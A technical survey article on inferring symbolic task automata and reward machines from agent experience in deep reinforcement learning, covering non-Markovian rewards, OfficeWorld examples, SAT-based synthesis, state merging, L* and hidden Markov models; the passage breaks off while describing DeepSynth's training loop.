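# Inferring symbolic task structure from experience in deep reinforcement learning

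## Tasks that depend on history, and the automata that describe them

Symbolic task inference is a group of machine learning methods that work out the stages of a task from the experience of an agent still learning to do it. The methods suit tasks in which success depends on several events happening in an order that nobody has told the agent. They output a finite automaton, a small diagram of states and arrows that a person can read and a learning algorithm can use. They draw on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, and on automata theory, which studies machines with finitely many states.

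In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a new state $s'$ together with a number, the reward $r$. Then it chooses again. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, in which a reward $k$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its face value; the discount factor $\gamma$ usually lies a little below 1, so that early rewards are worth more than late ones. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from there on. For an optimal policy the Q-values satisfy

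$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, starts from arbitrary guesses and after each step moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. A table can hold the values when there are few states. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in place of the table, which makes it possible to learn from images, at the price of the table's guarantee of converging to an optimal policy.

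All of this relies on the Markov assumption that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A problem that meets this assumption is a Markov decision process (MDP).

### When the current state is not enough

Many sensible rewards violate the Markov assumption. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) gives the examples of a robot that should bring coffee only after a request and a robot that may enter a restricted area only after acquiring permission. In both cases, the reward depends on what happened earlier, possibly much earlier. A non-Markovian reward is therefore a function of the whole history of states and actions, and it can't be written out as a table because there are infinitely many histories.

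The standard small example is OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 cells that *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses to explain its method. The agent moves up, down, left or right, always in the direction it chose, and stays put if it walks into a wall. The grid contains coffee machines, a mail room, an office, decorations that break when the agent steps on them, and four locations marked A, B, C and D. In the Coffee task, the agent has to visit a coffee machine and then the office. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode in failure. The task is still a usual first test. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses it as the first of five tasks. In the last of the five, the agent has to patrol A, B, C and D, then get mail and coffee in either order, then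 go to the office.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a short successful episode in which an agent gets coffee and takes it to an office. The agent starts in cell (4,6), moves left to the coffee machine at (3,6), returns to (4,6), then moves down twice to the office at (4,4). It is in (4,6) twice and has to act differently each time, moving left if it doesn't have coffee and down if it does.

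A policy that depends only on the coordinates must treat the two visits alike. If it always goes down from (4,6), it reaches the office without coffee and gets no reward. If it always goes left, it moves back and forth between that cell and the coffee machine. Choosing randomly between the two moves would eventually deliver the coffee, but with many wasted steps. Q-learning also has trouble, because the move from (4,5) into the office gives a reward of 1 on some occasions and 0 on others, and nothing in the state accounts for the difference. It therefore learns a value between the two, which is wrong in both cases.

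### From raw states to a machine

The remedy is to add to the state whatever part of the history matters. Doing this economically takes some vocabulary.

A proposition is a named high-level event or fact that is true or false at a given step. OfficeWorld has eight: $c$ for being at a coffee machine, $m$ for the mail room, $o$ for the office, $d$ for a decoration, and one for each of A to D. A labelling function maps each raw state or transition of the environment to its label, the set of propositions that are true there. The move from (4,6) to (3,6) gets the label $\{c\}$, and a move into an unmarked cell gets the empty label $\{\}$. Somebody has to supply this function, and most work assumes that it is always correct.

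A trace is the sequence of labels from one stretch of experience. The successful walk above has the trace

$$\langle\{\},\{c\},\{\},\{\},\{o\}\rangle,$$

five labels for four moves, because the starting cell has a label too. The coordinates are gone. Any other walk that visits the same kinds of place at the same steps has the same trace, in whatever grid it happens.

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, sort traces into goal traces, which end in success, dead-end traces, which end in a failure the agent cannot undo, and incomplete traces, which end in neither. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a trace positive if the system can produce it, whether or not it ends in success. A walk that ends on a broken decoration is therefore a positive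 trace, as is one that ends with coffee in the office.

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, an alphabet of symbols (here, the labels), a transition function $\delta$ that assigns a next state to each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It starts in $u_0$, processes a trace one label at a time, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. A task automaton is one whose states record progress through a task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a version with exactly one accepting state $u_A$, for success, and one rejecting state $u_R$, for failure. The automaton cannot leave either state.

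A reward machine adds an output: each transition also yields a reward. (Toro Icarte and colleagues define a more general machine whose states yield entire reward functions over environment states and actions, and name the version with plain numbers a simple reward machine. The simple version is enough for Coffee.) With the transitions that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give, and the rewards that the task prescribes, the Coffee machine in full is:

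| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no coffee yet | $c$ and not $o$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| | $c$ and $o$ | $u_A$ | 1 |
| | $d$ and not $c$ | $u_R$ | 0 |
| | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$: has coffee | $o$ | $u_A$ | 1 |
| | $d$ and not $o$ | $u_R$ | 0 |
| | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_A$: delivered | any | $u_A$ | 0 |
| $u_R$: failed | any | $u_R$ | 0 |

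On the trace above, the machine passes through $u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1, u_1, u_A$ and gives a reward of 1 at the last step. If the agent visits the office first, the machine stays in $u_0$, since $\{o\}$ meets none of the three conditions for leaving that state.

The second row covers a cell that is both coffee machine and office, which the standard grid does not contain. Published versions of the machine handle such double labels differently. Toro Icarte and colleagues require $o$ and not $d$ for the final reward, so a decoration in the office would make the delivery fail. In the table's version, it would not. Each special cell of the grid carries only one proposition, so the versions give the same result on every trace that OfficeWorld can produce.

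Such a machine cannot express every reward. A Markovian reward needs a single state. A reward that depends on history needs more, and a machine for it exists only if finitely many classes of history, each describable by a regular expression, are enough to determine the reward. Loops, alternatives and "never do this" constraints all meet this condition. So does a reward for the third coffee, since a few states are enough to count to three. A reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as the number of visits to a cell so far, does not.

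### The product

The agent uses the machine by acting in its product with the environment, where each state is a pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and machine state. When the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,u)$, the environment moves to $s'$ with its usual probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and the machine moves to $\delta(u,L(s,a,s'))$, where $L$ is the labelling function. OfficeWorld has 108 cells and the machine for the Coffee task has four states, which makes 432 pairs. The agent acts in at most half of them, because $u_A$ and $u_R$ end the episode. Some of the rest never occur, because stepping onto a cell with a coffee machine takes the agent out of $u_0$, so it cannot arrive there and still be without coffee.

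Cell $(4,6)$ is now two states, $((4,6),u_0)$ and $((4,6),u_1)$, and each can have its own action. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that has coffee and is two moves from its reward gets a value of 0.9 for going down and $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for going left, which adds two moves. Without coffee, going left is the first of four necessary moves and is worth 0.729, while going down adds two moves and is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The better action therefore depends on the machine state, and a learner that treated the two states as one would have no single correct value for "down".

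The reward becomes Markovian because $u$ contains everything the past contributes to future rewards. The machine's next state depends only on its current state and the new label, the label depends only on the latest move, and the reward depends on which transition the machine takes. Brafman and colleagues prove that when temporal logic formulas describe the rewards, the decision process with history-dependent rewards is equivalent to its product with the formulas' automata. This means that corresponding states have the same transition probabilities and corresponding histories earn the same rewards. An optimal policy for the product therefore yields an optimal policy for the original problem, which runs the automata over the history so far and takes the action that the product policy prescribes for the current environment state and automaton states.

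In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) extend the result to learning, where the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the formulas. The agent can use ordinary Q-learning, without anyone constructing the product explicitly, if it receives the automaton's current state as an extra input. Without that input, they point out, it could not act differently at different stages. In their setting, the agent need not observe the propositions. For example, a party robot may perceive only locations and people, while a separate component tracks who is a minor and who has already had a drink, and passes on only the state of its automaton.

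Both results assume an automaton that tracks the reward correctly. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite them to support the claim that the product makes the reward Markovian when the automaton is inferred from the agent's own traces. The results apply to that case only if the inferred automaton distinguishes any two histories that end in the same environment state but differ in their future rewards. For example, a single-state automaton accepts every trace, but pairing it with OfficeWorld leaves the Coffee reward as dependent on history as before.

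The number of states also matters, because most solution methods need more computation as it grows. Brafman and colleagues show that if the automaton for each reward formula is minimal, meaning that no smaller automaton accepts the same traces, the product is the smallest that still keeps the separate rewards apart. A new reward formula adds one component and leaves the others unchanged.

### Formulas and options

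Before anyone inferred automata from experience, designers wrote the task down as a formula. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf, extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next", "eventually" and "until". In it the condition for success in Coffee fits on one line:

$$\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(c\wedge(\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ o)\big),$$

or in words, no decoration until coffee, and from then on no decoration until the office. The formula is true or false of a trace. The automaton gives the same verdict and also has a current state after every step, which is the part the agent needs. Translation from formula to automaton is mechanical, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, though Brafman and colleagues note that its size is usually manageable. In the other direction, some small automata have no LTLf formula at all. A two-state machine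 that tracks whether the number of coffees so far is odd or even is an example. LDLf, a richer logic that incorporates regular expressions, closes this gap.

Automata are also easy to confuse with options, the usual building block of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into shorter ones. An option specifies how the agent acts, and it has three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. An option for walking to the coffee machine includes the policy for getting there, whereas the arrows in the automaton for the Coffee task are labelled only with the events that count as progress.

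The two combine easily, and Toro Icarte and colleagues do so by training one option for each arrow. But the resulting behavior can be suboptimal, because an option trained to bring about the next event as soon as possible heads for the nearest coffee machine, even when another one lies on a shorter route to the office. Tabular Q-learning on the plain product converges to the better route, provided it keeps trying every action in every pair.

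### Three things an automaton can describe

The Coffee machine describes what the agent must do to earn the reward. It has separate states where future rewards differ, and it does not depend on how much of the environment the agent has explored.

DeepSynth, a system by Hasanbeig and colleagues, infers an automaton from positive traces that the agent produced while exploring. They count the automaton as correct if it accepts all of those traces. Their main example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent must climb ladders and cross a rope to fetch a key, worth 100 points, and then open a door, worth 300. The inferred automaton has arrows for the ladders and the rope, which earn no points. An automaton that described only the reward could leave them out. DeepSynth's automaton is closer to a map of where the agent has been, and the ladders are relevant to it because they lead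 to the key.

An automaton can describe a policy's memory as well as a task. A trained recurrent network carries information from step to step, and the automaton represents which differences between histories still affect what the network does next. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues mention using automata this way to make policies encoded in neural networks easier to interpret.

All three can differ in the Coffee task. Suppose that in every episode the agent walks from its starting position to a coffee machine, through location A, and into the office, without crossing any cell twice or stepping on a decoration. The task machine is the one in the table, with four states, no mention of A, and a failure state for decorations. A machine that describes the observed behaviour, with empty labels left out, is a chain of coffee, A, office. It also has four states, but one of them represents a stage that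 doesn't affect the reward, and there is no failure state because no trace contains a failure. It also lacks a transition from coffee straight to the office, although that sequence would earn the full reward. The policy needs only one memory state, which is equivalent to having no memory, because the agent's position on this route determines its action.

Such a policy delivers the coffee every time from the original starting point, but fails if the start is moved to (4,6), because the route then has to double back. Giving the network the machine state as an input does not rule this out, since the network can learn to ignore an input it has never needed. Mistaking the chain for the task would lead to the wrong conclusion that the visit to A is compulsory, and mistaking the task machine for the policy would lead to the wrong conclusion that the agent remembers the coffee.

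## Inferring an automaton from traces

A person who knew the task wrote the Coffee machine. An agent that does not know its task must infer an automaton from traces, and infinitely many automata fit any finite set of traces. The most general is a single-state automaton that accepts everything, and the most specific has a separate branch for each trace and accepts only those traces. Useful automata lie between these extremes, and inference algorithms differ mainly in how they choose one.

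### A search for the smallest machine

In *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces* (2020), Jeppu, Melham and colleagues developed the algorithm that DeepSynth uses to infer automata. They designed it to turn long logs from hardware and software, such as a USB controller or the Linux scheduler, into diagrams that engineers can read. It learns only from positive traces. Every state of the automaton is accepting, so the automaton rejects a trace only if the trace leads to a state with no transition for the next label.

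The algorithm represents the unknown automaton as a list of transition templates. Each template $(q,p,q')$ stands for a transition from state $q$ to state $q'$ with label $p$. The labels come from the traces, and the states are variables that take values from 1 to $N$, the number of states allowed. The trace "wood, grass, table" produces the templates $(q_1,\text{wood},q_1')$, $(q_2,\text{grass},q_2')$ and $(q_3,\text{table},q_3')$, together with the constraints $q_1'=q_2$ and $q_2'=q_3$, so that each transition begins where the previous one ended. Another constraint makes the automaton deterministic by forbidding transitions with the same label from one state to different states.

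Together the constraints form one Boolean formula. A SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make such a formula true or establishes that there are none, then decides whether an automaton with $N$ states exists. The search begins at $N=1$ and raises $N$ by one after each failure, so the first success uses the fewest states possible. (Jeppu and colleagues put the question in reverse. They wrote a small C program asserting that no such automaton exists and ran a model checker on it. A counterexample to the assertion is the automaton.)

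With these constraints alone, the search would always stop at $N=1$, because one state with a loop for every label satisfies them all. *DeepSynth* (2019), the first paper on that system, notes that automata built from positive traces alone tend to over-generalise. To correct this, the algorithm runs a compliance check. It lists every sequence of $l$ labels that a path through the candidate automaton can produce, starting from any state, and looks for each one in the traces. If a sequence appears in no trace, the algorithm adds a constraint that blocks it and runs the solver again, with more states if necessary. A larger $l$ makes the automaton match the traces more closely.

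Jeppu and colleagues chose $l=2$ because it keeps the problem manageable for the solver and, in their view, does not over-generalise. However, a very small example shows that $l=2$ can over-generalise.

### Wood, grass and a table

Suppose an agent in a crafting game produces two traces, "wood, grass, table" and "grass, wood, table", both from the initial state. With $l=2$, the compliance check permits four pairs of consecutive labels: wood–grass, grass–table, grass–wood and wood–table. It blocks every other pair, including wood–wood, grass–grass and any pair that starts with table.

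The start needs an arrow for wood and an arrow for grass. The state after wood cannot have a wood arrow, and the state after grass cannot have a grass arrow, so neither can be the start. They also differ from each other, because the first trace continues from wood to grass. The state after table has no arrows at all. That makes four states, and four are enough:

| State | On wood | On grass | On table |
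|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to W | go to G | – |
| W | – | go to G | go to End |
| G | go to W | – | go to End |
| End | – | – | – |

This machine accepts both traces. It also accepts "wood, table", by going from Start to W to End, although the agent never produced that trace. The check covers only pairs, and the pair wood–table occurs in the second trace. For the same reason, the machine accepts "grass, table" and lets the agent alternate between wood and grass forever.

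With $l=3$, a path of three arrows must read either "wood, grass, table" or "grass, wood, table". This rules out loops, which would produce other sequences, and it rules out any path of four arrows. The trace "wood, grass, table" therefore passes through four different states. The state after an initial grass must be a fifth. It can't be W, because then "wood, wood, table" would be a path, and it can't be Start or lie further along the chain without creating a loop or a path that is too long. The two traces can share their last two states:

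| State | On wood | On grass | On table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to W | go to G | – |
| W | – | go to Both | – |
| G | go to Both | – | – |
| Both | – | – | go to End |
| End | – | – | – |

This five-state machine accepts the two traces, along with their beginnings, and nothing else.

Whether the extra sequences are mistakes depends on what the automaton is supposed to describe, and the two traces are compatible with three possibilities. If the task is to bring both materials to the table, $l=2$ is too loose. If the task needs only wood, as in the first Minecraft task that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, "wood, table" is a success that the stricter machine excludes. If the automaton is only meant to record what the agent can do, "grass, table" is probably fine, since an agent can walk from grass to a table.

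Hasanbeig and colleagues write that $l$ does not affect the correctness of the automaton. This is true only by their standard, under which an automaton is correct if it accepts all the input traces. The one-state machine also meets that standard. *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]* (2021) applies the same standard to the same software, requiring an automaton that accepts "at least" the traces supplied.

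### Long traces

The formula grows with the traces, and solvers slow down badly on large formulas. The algorithm therefore slides a window of $w$ labels along each trace and keeps only the distinct segments, which are few when the traces are repetitive. A window of one label would guarantee only that each label appears somewhere in the automaton. Jeppu and colleagues tried random window lengths from two labels up to the whole trace, got the same automaton every time, and settled on $w=3$.

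On a log of 2,076 events from a serial port, segmentation cut the running time from 23,590 seconds to 60. On a log of 20,165 events from the Linux kernel, the search took less than nine minutes with segmentation and had not finished after 16 hours without it.

An automaton can contain every segment and still reject a whole trace. In the wood and grass example, a window of two labels produces only the four permitted pairs, and the states W, G and End are enough to contain them. But W has no wood arrow and G has no grass arrow, so the automaton rejects at least one of the traces whichever state is initial.

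The algorithm that Jeppu and colleagues published in 2020 does not check for this, but the version that Hasanbeig and colleagues describe does. It runs the traces through the automaton, finds the shortest prefix that the automaton rejects, adds constraints for that prefix and searches again, repeating this until the automaton accepts every trace. In the example, if G is the initial state, the rejected prefix is "grass". Adding constraints for it restores the separate Start state and the four-state machine. DeepSynth uses the default settings, $w=3$ and $l=2$.

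The same procedure lets an automaton grow while an agent explores. New traces add states and arrows without removing existing ones, which helps a learner that has already trained a network for each state. But the automaton may no longer be the smallest possible. With $l=2$, the single trace "wood" requires two states, because nothing may follow wood. If the trace "wood, wood, wood" arrives later, one state with a loop would accept both traces, but an automaton that keeps its old structure still has two states.

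### Traces with rewards

An algorithm that uses only positive traces cannot learn from failures. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) pair each sequence of labels with the sequence of rewards that the agent received. They then look for a minimal reward machine, one with the fewest states among those that reproduce all these rewards. For each number $k$, they write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a consistent machine with $k$ states exists, and they increase $k$ from 1 until the solver succeeds. They need no parameter $l$, because the rewards rule out machines that are too permissive.

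How well this works depends on which failures the agent has seen. Suppose the task is to bring both wood and grass to the table, in either order, for a reward of 1. The true machine has four states (nothing, wood only, grass only, both) if the episode ends at the reward. The inferred machine grows towards it as follows:

| Traces so far | Fewest states | What the machine pays for |
|---|---|---|
| The two successes | 1 | any visit to the table |
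| plus "table", no reward | 2 | several possibilities, such as wood and then table |
| plus "wood, table" and "grass, table", no reward | 3 | any two materials and then table |
| plus "wood, wood, table", no reward | 4 | both materials, though "grass, grass" may still count |

The three-state machine counts materials without distinguishing them, because no trace so far has required the distinction. Only a trace in which the agent brings two pieces of wood and gets nothing would correct this over-generalisation.

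Xu and colleagues collect such traces during training, saving each episode whose rewards contradict the current machine. They prove that if episodes are long enough and exploration is unlimited, the inferred machine eventually gives the right rewards on every label sequence the environment can produce. The proof relies on the machine being minimal. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, so the running time can grow very quickly, and they used a faster method without this guarantee in their experiments.

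Hasanbeig and colleagues object that reward-based inference gives little help when the reward is hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge, every reward is 0 until the agent reaches the key, so the minimal consistent machine before then has one state and offers no guidance. DeepSynth can direct exploration before the agent reaches the key by using its automaton's states for the ladders.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also learn from outcomes, but they use inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. The background knowledge describes how an automaton processes a trace, and the learned rules are the automaton's arrows, such as "from $u_0$ to $u_1$ if $c$ and not $o$". Under these rules, every goal trace must end in the accepting state, every dead-end trace in the rejecting state, and every incomplete trace in neither.

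Rules have the advantage that they can ignore propositions. In the basic SAT encoding, each label is a single symbol, so an arrow for $\{c\}$ does not cover $\{c,m\}$, whereas the condition "$c$ and not $o$" covers both. But more propositions mean more possible conditions to search through. Hasanbeig and colleagues also point out that this learner needs an upper bound on the distance between automaton states in advance, which may be hard to supply without knowing the task.

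### Machines that predict the next observation

Reproducing the rewards is not enough when the agent cannot see the whole environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cookie domain. An orange, a green and a blue room open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again.

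One of the propositions is that the agent has just eaten a cookie. A single-state machine that outputs a reward of 1 whenever this is true reproduces every reward, so it is the minimal consistent machine. But it is useless, because an agent that has found the green room empty needs to remember that the cookie must be in the blue one, which a single state cannot record.

Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for a machine whose state contains everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next. They call a machine perfect if, for every history of observations $o$ and actions $a$,

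$$\Pr(o_{t+1},r_t\mid o_0,a_0,\ldots,o_t,a_t)=\Pr(o_{t+1},r_t\mid o_t,x_t,a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the machine's state at step $t$. In other words, once the agent knows the machine state and the current observation, the rest of the history adds nothing. An optimal policy that uses only these two inputs is then optimal for the original problem. The perfect machine for the cookie domain has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

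Testing this condition directly would require a predictive model for every candidate machine, which is expensive when the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a simpler score based on labels. For each machine state $u$ and label $\sigma$, let $N_{u,\sigma}$ be the set of labels that came next anywhere in the traces. They minimise

$$\sum_i\sum_t\log\left|N_{x_{i,t},\,L(e_{i,t})}\right|,$$

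where $i$ runs over traces, $t$ over steps, and $L(e_{i,t})$ is the label at that step. The fewer labels that can follow, the better the score. The number of states must stay below a maximum that the user sets.

The hallway shows how memory improves the score. Toro Icarte and colleagues usually remove consecutive repetitions from the traces first, so the next label after the hallway is always a room. A one-state machine must allow five next labels: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. Each exit from the hallway then adds a penalty of $\log 5\approx1.61$. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the green room, only three labels remain possible and the penalty falls to $\log 3\approx1.10$.

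With unlimited traces from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit achieves the best possible score. But a machine with the best score may not be perfect, because the score counts which labels are possible and ignores how likely they are. A state that changes only these probabilities therefore doesn't improve the score.

The original 2019 version of the method minimised the score with Tabu search. This starts from some machine and repeatedly moves to the best of the machines that differ from it by a small change, such as a redirected arrow. A list of recent moves keeps the search from cycling through the same machines. The search doesn't guarantee that the final machine is the best possible. The 2021 version adds three other solvers, one of which, a local search with restarts, consistently found better machines than Tabu search.

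Hasanbeig and colleagues compared their SAT-based method with the Tabu version on the cookie domain and two similar problems, using traces of up to about 8,000 labels. The running time of Tabu search grew linearly with trace length, while that of the SAT-based method levelled off and stayed much lower because later traces contained little that the automaton did not already accept. They acknowledge that the methods have different purposes, since Tabu search is meant to identify what an agent needs to remember and the SAT-based method describes the sequences the agent has produced.

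The two methods differ in more than running time, because the faster one solved an easier problem. For the cookie domain, the SAT-based automaton has eight states, against four in the perfect machine. By Hasanbeig and colleagues' description, its state $q_2$ lies both on the path to the button and at the beginning of both paths to the cookie. An agent in $q_2$ can't tell from the automaton whether it has already pressed the button, which is the first thing the perfect machine records, yet they say that the automaton captures the behaviour accurately. The comparison of running times also leaves out the local search with restarts.

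### Merging states

An older approach works in the opposite direction, from a large machine to a small one. It begins with a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a trace, and merges states that appear equivalent. The classic method, kTails, merges two states if the same sequences of up to $k$ labels can follow them.

The two wood and grass traces give a tree of seven states. The states after "wood, grass" and "grass, wood" can both be followed only by "table", so they merge, and so do the two final states. Without a solver, this merging produces the same five-state machine that the SAT search finds at $l=3$.

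State merging tends to stop too early on longer traces. Jeppu and colleagues compared their algorithm with MINT, a state-merging tool, on six system logs. For a log of 259 USB events, MINT returned 91 states in 35 seconds, while their algorithm returned seven in an hour. For a counter that runs up to 128 and back, MINT returned 377 states and their algorithm returned four. MINT produced no model for the two logs with more than 20,000 events.

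Hasanbeig and colleagues repeated the comparison on the seven Minecraft tasks and tried several configurations of MINT. It was again faster, but its automata were either very large or so general that some had a single state. They report the best fit for two tasks:

| | MINT | SAT-based synthesis | True task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 5 (grass, then smith table) | 49 states | 6 states | 3 states |
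| Task 6 (iron, wood, then smith table) | 14 states | 5 states | 4 states |

The SAT-based automata are much smaller than MINT's but still larger than the tasks require. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't know the task has to treat every label before the reward as a possible requirement. They left training an agent with MINT's automata to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how the difference in size affects learning.

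Rewards make merging safer because the algorithm can check each merge against them. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method based on RPNI, a merging algorithm for examples with known outcomes. It tries one merge at a time, keeps it if the machine still reproduces every observed reward, and undoes it otherwise. This takes polynomial time, but the resulting machine depends on the order of the merges and may not be minimal, so the convergence proof no longer applies. Xu and colleagues report that the policies usually became optimal anyway. In a driving task, the inferred machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every label sequence that could occur.

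### Asking questions

All of these methods use whatever traces the agent has, whereas Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) gets the information it needs by sending a teacher two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a particular sequence belongs to the target, which here means whether it completes the task. An equivalence query tests whether a whole automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a sequence on which it fails.

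L* keeps a table of the answers, with a row for each beginning it has considered and a column for each continuation. Two beginnings that lead to different answers for the same continuation must end in different states. In the crafting example, one membership query about "wood, table" resolves the ambiguity left by the two original traces. If every answer is correct, L* finds the smallest automaton for the task using a number of queries polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

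Finding a teacher is difficult in reinforcement learning. The environment can answer a membership query, but this requires producing the exact sequence of labels in it, which may be as hard as the task itself. Usually nothing can answer an equivalence query, which is the reason Hasanbeig and colleagues give for not using L*.

In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) replaced each kind of answer with a test. For membership queries, a demonstrator who can already move around the environment carries out the sequence and observes whether it completes the task. For equivalence queries, they train a policy with the proposed automaton and measure how often the policy succeeds. If the success rate is above a threshold, they accept the automaton. Otherwise, they use simulated runs to find a counterexample.

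Both substitutes change what L* guarantees. When the demonstrator cannot carry out a sequence, the answer is "no", so the automaton does not distinguish impossible sequences from possible ones that fail. A policy can also succeed nearly every time with a wrong automaton if the errors concern sequences the policy never produces. Such an automaton may be good enough for control, but it is a less reliable description of the task.

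### Noisy rewards and hidden stages

Exact methods have trouble with noise. If the same sequence of labels earns a reward in one trace but not in another, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both. If the traces differ in some irrelevant way, a consistent machine may exist, but it will have extra states to fit the noise.

In *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior*, Christoffersen, Li and colleagues (2023) train an automaton to predict whether a trace earns a reward, using a learner that tolerates some errors and penalises extra transitions. In one test, the agent must visit two opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid in order. In a noisy version, the environment withheld the reward from 10% of successful traces and made 10% of actions random. Their method still learned a good policy from fewer samples than a recurrent neural network did.

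Another of their tests shows what this tolerance allows. In a corridor of ten squares, the agent has to reach the right end and then the left end. Two runs produced different automata. In one, the last transition happens at the fourth square from the left, which every successful agent crosses on its way to the left end. This automaton wrongly predicts a reward for an agent that turns back at that square. It is still sufficient for an optimal policy because it separates the time before the agent visits the right end from the time after.

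A stochastic reward machine handles noise in the rewards more explicitly, by giving each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. To infer one, the learner needs an assumption about the noise. For example, if the noise never exceeds a known bound $\varepsilon$, two rewards from the same transition can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the learner can search for the smallest machine that satisfies this limit. The bound has to be small compared with the differences between rewards that the machine must distinguish. A withheld reward changes a 1 into a 0, and if the bound were loose enough to allow this, success and failure could also share a transition.

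Toro Icarte and colleagues handle rewards more simply. They search for a machine without using the rewards, then assign each transition the average reward observed there. Averaging smooths out noise, but it also hides a real difference if the machine has merged two stages with different rewards.

Hidden Markov models also make the states probabilistic, assuming that an unseen state changes at random from step to step and influences what the agent observes. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models*, treat the combination of environment state and task stage as the hidden state. They estimate its transition probabilities with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between inferring the likely hidden states and updating the probabilities. They then extract a deterministic automaton from the result. Baum–Welch updates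 never worsen the fit to the data, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Hasanbeig and colleagues consider this approach not directly comparable with theirs, partly because it does not alternate between inferring the automaton and learning a policy.

### The methods side by side

| Family | Input needed | Guarantee | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT synthesis from positive traces | Positive traces, $l$ and $w$ | Accepts every input trace | Joins familiar fragments into sequences that never occurred; turns incidental events into stages |
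| Minimal consistent reward machine | Traces with rewards, including failures | Reproduces every observed reward with the fewest states; correct in the limit for sequences the environment can produce | Merges stages that no failure has yet separated; has a single state until the first reward |
| Inductive logic programming | Goal, dead-end and incomplete traces, and limits on the search | Gives every input trace the right outcome | Accepts conditions that are too broad when the traces contain few failures |
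| Search for predictive machines | Traces and a maximum number of states | With unlimited data, a perfect machine has the best score | Stops at a machine that is not the best; ignores differences in probability |
| State merging | Positive traces, or traces with rewards | With RPNI, consistency with the rewards in polynomial time | Far too many states, or far too few |
| L* | Correct answers to membership and equivalence queries | The exact minimal automaton | Inherits any mistake in the answers |
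| Hidden Markov models | Observation sequences and a number of hidden states | A fit that never gets worse during training | Settles on a local optimum |
| Stochastic reward machines | Traces with noisy rewards and an assumption about the noise | Depends on that assumption | Merges real differences in reward that are smaller than the assumed noise |

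## Learning the task and the policy together

Inference needs informative traces, and an untrained agent rarely produces them. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, random play often reaches the ladder on the right but hardly ever the key, so an automaton inferred from these traces has no steps past the ladder. Traces that include the key require a policy that already gets most of the way there, but the automaton was meant to help the agent learn such a policy.

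The usual approach is to alternate between learning the automaton and learning the policy. A crude automaton leads to a slightly better policy, which produces longer traces from which a better automaton can be learned. A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that a goal is fifty moves away, that the agent has four moves to choose from at each step, and that only one path leads to the goal. Random moves follow that path about once in $4^{50}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{30}$. If an automaton marks a stage after every ten moves, and the agent learns to return reliably to the last stage it reached, each further stage takes about $4^{10}$ attempts, or a million, and the whole path takes about five million.

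### DeepSynth's loop

DeepSynth begins by exploring at random and storing each step with its label. Once it has stored a preset number of steps, the synthesis algorithm builds a first automaton from the resulting traces. DeepSynth then creates a separate neural network and replay buffer for each automaton state. A replay buffer stores recent steps, and the learner draws random samples from it because successive steps are too similar to be good training data in their original order.

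From then on, each step of the game goes as follows:

1. The network for the current automaton state $q$ estimates the value of every action. The agent takes the best one or, with a probability that shrinks during training, a random one.
2. The environment returns a new image, and the labelling function determines which objects the character is touching.
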